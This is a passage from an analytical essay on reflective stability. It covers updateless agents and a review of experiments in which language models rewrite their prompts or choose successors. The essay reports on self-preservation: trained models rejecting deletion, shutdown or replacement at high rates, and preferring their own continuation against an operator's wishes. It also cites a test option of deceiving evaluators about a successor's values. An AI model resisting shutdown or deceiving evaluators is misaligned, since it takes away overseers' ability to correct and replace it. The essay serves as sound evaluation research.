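An ordinary expected utility maximiser updates on this, sees that paying gets it nothing, and refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × £10,000 − ½ × £100 = £4,950, so the same maximiser would have replaced itself with a successor that pays, given the chance. The theorem's setups exclude such cases, because the £10,000 on tails depends on what the successor would have done on heads.

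The updateless agent pays. It does not want to change itself before or after the toss, because it judges every successor using the same prior.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, says that reflective stability led him to reject utility. In the usual argument for independence, you imagine that a coin has landed and ruled out one branch of a lottery, so what you would have received in that branch should no longer affect your choice. Garrabrant points out that this is the same step as updating and forgetting the other possible worlds. An agent that takes this step will pay to rewrite itself before a counterfactual mugging. If an agent doesn't take it, the agent has no reason to accept the argument for independence, and without independence it need not have a utility function.

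Such an agent might strictly prefer a mixture of two outcomes to either of them, as Machina's mother does. Garrabrant's example is a couple who disagree about a big decision and have no good way to compensate each other, so they prefer a coin toss to either outcome.

The argument removes a reason to accept independence, but it doesn't show that updateless agents must violate it. A reader pointed out that updateless decision theory, the best-known proposal of this kind, still has a utility function. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that it could use any complete ranking of lotteries instead. The agent would then follow the policy that leads to the highest-ranked lottery. Expected utility maximisers are therefore only one kind of updateless agent.

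Another reader saw a danger in that freedom. An updateless agent makes only one choice, picking a policy in a state of total ignorance. Its preferences could then be anything, because there is no other choice for them to conflict with. As in the mother's case, the remedy is to state the outcomes beforehand and require one ranking of lotteries for every problem the agent might face.

A fixed plan can protect even an agent with circular preferences from a money pump, because the agent can plan to stop before it completes the circle. But Thornley notes that the agent must then, at some step, choose an option it strictly disprefers. Agents with preferential gaps never have to do this, because their plans only decide between options when neither is preferred. A complete ranking of lotteries rules out circular preferences.

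Updateless agents resemble resolute ones, and some writers use the two words interchangeably, but Thornley prefers to distinguish them. A resolute agent keeps to a plan it has made. If it first hears of the predictor's game after the coin has landed heads, it has no plan to keep. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it would have planned to.

The starting point therefore matters. An agent that updated until nine o'clock and then became updateless would plan from what it knew at nine. It would pay after losing a toss at ten, but not after a toss it saw land heads at eight. An agent that plans from before all evidence also needs beliefs, and Halpern and Koller's example of the colourful object showed that beliefs held in ignorance can depend on the vocabulary. A claim that an updateless agent is stable should therefore state the agent's starting beliefs as well as its ranking.

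Small changes to the predictor or the coin cause less trouble. Paying remains the better policy with a fair coin as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time, and with a perfect predictor until the chance of tails falls to about 1%. The agent also rejects non-payers for the right reason, because it would accept any successor that pays, whatever its program.

Garrabrant thinks systems that can easily inspect and modify themselves might soon become updateless. He argues that the reasons to expect such systems to develop a utility function are also reasons to expect them to stop updating, and possibly to end up with no utility function.

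A definition of stability can therefore exclude the agent that switches at noon and still admit agents other than expected utility maximisers, but each of these alternatives needs something extra.

| Agent | Same verdict under every fair description | Survives small changes | Rejects successors for what they would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts risks already borne, like the mother | Yes, with a ranking fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Passes if its successor knows the history |
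| Has gaps and looks ahead | Yes, with the same trading rule | No, a tiny payment can fill the gaps | Only if they would choose something it disprefers | Fails to keep its gaps unless it values them |
| Updateless | Yes, with its ranking and starting beliefs fixed in advance | Yes, in the case of the predictor | Yes | Passes, with or without a utility function |

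## What tests on language models show

We could work out which successors the mother or the updateless agent would pick because their choice rules were written down. Nobody can write down a language model's choice rule, which lies in billions of numerical parameters, so we have to offer the model choices and see what it picks.

To make a prediction about a language model's reflective stability, we have to specify beforehand what counts as a successor like it, which successors will be on offer, and which of them we expect it to turn down. Suppose a firm's model answers customers' questions and replies "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. "The model will keep its honesty" is too vague to test, but the first trial could disprove the prediction that, given two equally fast replacements, the model will turn down the one that guesses when it lacks an answer.

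### Asking a model about its own preferences

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test language models for stability in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They worried that a model might lose a property its designers gave it. To finish a long task, a model has to notice when an approach is failing, return to the goal behind it and try something else. A model that does this well may one day also reconsider the aim "do what these people want", and drop it if it doesn't hold up under scrutiny.

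They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, for both parts of this account. To study stepping back, they told the models to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, and asked them at intervals whether to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The equations were meant to be unsolvable by factoring, but two that appear in the paper reduce to (*x* − 5)² = 0 and (*x* − 13)(*x* − 3) = 0, so at least some of the switches were unnecessary.

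The other experiment used Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to build a deck. The researchers drew six cards at random, asked the model which card in each pair it would rather have, and looked for circles like the one with the apple, bread and chocolate. They then showed the model one of its circles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the circle. Across 50 draws, GPT-4 had far fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question.

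If a successor must have the same preferences, GPT-4 was unstable wherever its preferences were circular. Some of the wordings asked about keeping the circle and others about removing it, so GPT-4 wasn't just saying yes. But Lucassen and colleagues report no trial in which they offered to remove a sensible preference, and a model that accepts any repair would have given the same answers. Some circles may also not have reflected real preferences, because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, and a model that leaned towards the first card named could contradict itself.

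GPT-4 also changed nothing. It wrote that it would remove the circle, but nobody asked it about the cards again to check whether the circle was gone. Later researchers let models make the changes themselves.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopted it, discarded it or declared that it was finished. When it adopted a prompt, the next round started from that one.

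Each model did three assignments three times each, for a total of 54 runs. "Freedom" had no set goal, "happiness" was to make a happier version of the model, and "improvement" was to make a better version, with the model deciding what "better" meant. The usual limit was 20 rounds.

A model that stops has chosen its present version over any further rewrite, so we can read each run as a series of choices between successors. The table gives the number of runs in which each model stopped, and the share of its drafts that it didn't adopt:

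| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped rewriting their prompts in every run, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs, and when Stroganov let one of its other runs continue, it was still rewriting after 101 rounds. Every model adopted at least one new prompt in every run. If a successor's prompt must have the same text for it to count as like the model, no model was stable from the start, though the Claude models soon became stable.

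For some models, stopping depended on the assignment. Grok-4 always stopped under the freedom and happiness assignments but never under improvement, where a technical limit cut it off after 18 or 19 rounds. GPT-5.1 always stopped under freedom and never under happiness. Any claim about whether Grok-4 stops therefore has to specify the assignment. These differences don't show that the models fail the requirement to survive small changes, because a new assignment isn't a small change. Each model had only three runs per assignment, so one different outcome would change a stopping rate by 33 percentage points.

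A model's choice of prompt can also depend on chance. A model that adopts a prompt because of one randomly generated conversation might have rejected it after another. In the 631 notes they wrote during the improvement runs, the models never considered that an apparent difference between two prompts might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to find out.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 88 drafts and adopted 25, while GPT-4o adopted 243 out of 252. These rates don't establish that either model meets the requirement that an agent turn down some successors because of what they would do, since each model wrote the drafts it chose from. A model that polishes a prompt twice before adopting the third draft has a rejection rate of two thirds, even if it never refused a change it disliked. Learning why a model rejected a draft would require swapping what two drafts do and checking whether its choice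 follows the behavior.

### Whether new words meant new behaviour

In GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in each prompt were typically new. Between versions 49 and 50 of the long run, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections but changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and called the result a remarkable evolution.

Stroganov sampled such changes from the improvement runs to find out whether they affected the answers. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, working under the old prompt, then judged which answer was better. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and if the two judgements disagreed, Stroganov recorded the answers as indistinguishable.

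All 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons came out as indistinguishable. As with the delivery program, the verdict depends on the sameness relation. GPT-4o looks unstable if a successor must have the same text, but unchanged if the successor only has to give answers that GPT-4o can't tell apart.

The result is suspiciously regular, though. If GPT-4o had been guessing, its two guesses would have agreed about half the time, giving around ten verdicts by luck. The chance of getting none is about one in a million. GPT-4o more likely judged by position, for example by preferring whichever answer came first. Stroganov acknowledges that "indistinguishable" means an answer's position mattered more than its content. A judge with this habit can miss real differences, so the audit is weak evidence that the answers were alike. The cosmetic edits also suggest they were alike, but a different judge would have to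 confirm it.

The audit found that GPT-5.1's changes did harm more often than good. The old prompt won eight comparisons, the new one won three, and seven were indistinguishable. If each clear verdict were a coin toss, the new prompts would do at least this badly about 11% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won seven comparisons out of ten, but six of the ten compared its first prompt with having none. As Stroganov notes, the method provides almost no evidence about models that stop early, because there are few later changes to compare.

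Stroganov also checked whether the prompts kept the same values. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the final prompts of most runs. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared between one version and the next. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentions helpfulness, but we can't tell from the text whether the model became less helpful.

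Shared values are also a coarse test of sameness. On average, two final prompts from the same model shared 59% of the value themes found in either one, compared with 48% for prompts from different models. By this measure, replacing a model with a competitor's would often look like a small change.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents a short statement of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured bold changes and another favoured caution. In the main experiments, the software restored the statement before every session, so agents kept it without having to reject any changes to it.

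On one programming-contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite their statements. Score differences between agents with different values shrank to about a third of their earlier size. The bold agents did worse than before and the cautious ones did better. Most statements became specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

The wording of the statements was therefore unstable. The narrower gap in scores doesn't show that the agents came to share values, because different approaches can earn similar scores. It is also unclear which aim the agents should have kept. Their instructions were to advance their values and to improve the program, so an agent that drops a statement because it hinders the program abandons one aim to serve the other.

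### What the model means by "I"

Hao and Ho changed the models' weights instead of their prompts, by training versions of five models to use "I" for different things. They then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of those things and leave the work unaffected, and asked each version to approve or reject the proposal. Averaged over the five models, the rejection rates were:

| What "I" refers to | Proposal | Untrained models | Version trained on this meaning | The other four versions |
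|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Delete them and install others | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| The running process | End it and start another | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| The model family | Retire the whole series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| The goal | Replace it | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| The preferences | Replace them | 97% | 91% | 67% |

I calculated these averages from the rates that Hao and Ho list for each model, and the averages don't match the paper's headline result. Hao and Ho report that the training raised rejection above the untrained models' rates by 45 points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. The figure for preferences can't be right, because the untrained models already rejected that proposal 97% of the time. The headline figures are close to the gaps between the last two columns of the table.

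On that reading, each version defended what it had learned to call "I" more strongly than the other versions defended it. Resistance was clearly higher than in the untrained models in only three of five cases. This comparison is also shaky, because one of the untrained models refused to decide on most of the proposals.

Another scenario comes closer to the swap that the rejection requirement calls for. A maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. The substitute is either identical to the model or comes from a different series, with different weights, memories, goal and preferences. Both would meet the requirements of the job. The approval rates were:

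| What "I" refers to | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 74% | 18% |
| The model family | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |

The two proposals differ only in the substitute, so four of the trained versions accepted or rejected it largely because of what it was like. This is better evidence of selective rejection than the discarded drafts provide. But the unrelated substitute differs in every respect, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The scenario also doesn't describe anything that this substitute would do differently.

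The version that identified with its weights usually accepted deletion as long as an identical copy survived, while the version that identified with its running process nearly always refused, because that process would end. If a researcher asks whether a model will "preserve itself", different models can interpret "itself" differently, and 1,200 short training dialogues can change the interpretation. A usable question specifies what would be preserved, for example by asking whether the model will choose a successor with the same goal.

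The results on choosing a successor need similarly careful interpretation. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor their continuation in nearly half of their answers, which Hao and Ho describe as going against the operator's instruction. But in the scenario, the operator asks only for a successor and leaves its configuration to the model. The continuation option also doesn't specify whom the successor would obey.

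In another question, the models chose between successors that kept the present system's family, goal or preferences and successors that had different ones. Hao and Ho conclude that the models wanted to continue themselves. But they also asked three of the five models to configure a successor for an unrelated system, and the answers were similar. Averaged over those three models, the trained versions kept their own family in 93% of answers and the unrelated system's family in 80%. The corresponding figures were 97% and 93% for goals, and 94% and 87% for preferences. Most of the effect therefore looks like a tendency to leave things as they are.

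The wording of the options also affected the results. When Hao and Ho asked what to carry over to a second system, the versions that identified with their family ranked "the archive of earlier checkpoints" first in under 2% of answers. When the option read "the current model series" and included planned successors, they ranked it first in 63%. The second option covers more than the first, so the two are not equivalent, but a claim about "lineage" could still pass or fail depending on which one the researchers used.

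No model had the means to carry out any of these choices. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random elements of training). Asking one version the same question 192 times shows how that version answers, but not whether the same training with a different seed would produce a similar version. Using five different models only partly makes up for this.

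Imagined choices can also test two things at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test item in which the bad option is to give a successor the model's own values while making evaluators believe that the successor follows the official specification. A model might reject this option because it has an aversion to deception or because it has no preference for passing on its values.

### A test with real successors

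AI agents can now train models themselves, so a test can use real successors instead of imagined ones. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents six days to turn the same raw model of about 30 billion parameters into a useful assistant. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which trained version to submit. All ten produced a working assistant, then had three more days to improve it using people's votes on its answers.

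These assistants weren't successors to the agents, since they were all trained from the same raw model. Huang and colleagues judged them by benchmarks and by people's votes, neither of which compares an assistant's aims with those of the agent that trained it. The agents' instructions didn't mention safety, and during the second stage, one assistant's score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. An agent can evidently remove a safeguard without deciding to. A test of what a model would choose must therefore let the model find out what each candidate does.

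Suppose the firm wants to know whether its model will keep admitting ignorance. Before the test, it writes down 200 questions that have no known answer and counts a successor as similar to the model if it admits ignorance on at least 190 of them. The firm keeps these questions from the model and has someone else mark the answers, to avoid the problem with GPT-4o acting as its own judge. Only the answers count, so rewording a successor's prompt or storing its weights in another format doesn't change the verdict.

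The firm then trains the candidates. Some are honest and some guess, but they are otherwise as similar as possible. The model can question them before it chooses. Several kinds of menu are necessary, because different choice rules can lead to the same pick:

| Menu | A model that wants honest answers | A model that always picks its exact copy | A model that keeps whatever is in place | A model that wants the highest score on ordinary questions |
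|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy, or a guesser with a higher score | Copy | Copy | Copy | Guesser |
| Two new versions with equal scores, one honest and one a guesser | Honest | Either | Honest | Either |
| For another firm's guessing model: the same two new versions | Honest | Either | Guesser | Either |

The third menu is included because of Hao and Ho's result with the unrelated system. A preference for honest answers gives a model reason to choose the honest version there too, while a habit of preserving things would lead it to choose the guesser.

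To test whether the model rejects guessers because they guess, the firm trains each pair of candidates twice. The second time, the honest candidate and the guesser swap roles but keep their names, positions and speeds. The model should choose the honest candidate both times. To test whether small changes affect the choice, the firm shuffles the candidates, renames them, rewords the request and adds or removes a rival. It also raises the guesser's score on ordinary questions one point at a time.

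The firm might predict that the model will choose the honest version in at least 36 of 40 such menus when the guesser leads by at most two points. A model choosing at random would reach 36 about once in eleven million attempts.

The choices should also take effect, so inside a closed test system the chosen version takes over and makes the next choice, for perhaps five handovers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* explains that one handover isn't enough because a guarantee about how one version selects successors needs checking again once a changed version does the selecting. The firm compares each successor with the original standard of 190 questions, not with its immediate predecessor, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. It then repeats the test with several starting models, trained with different random seeds.

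None of this requires an enormous budget. One of the agents in Huang and colleagues' first stage produced its assistant with 19 hours of graphics processor time. If the firm's model keeps choosing the honest version until the guesser leads by four points, its margin is four points. The firm then shouldn't let the model decide whether to accept a supplier's guessing model that scores five points higher as its replacement.
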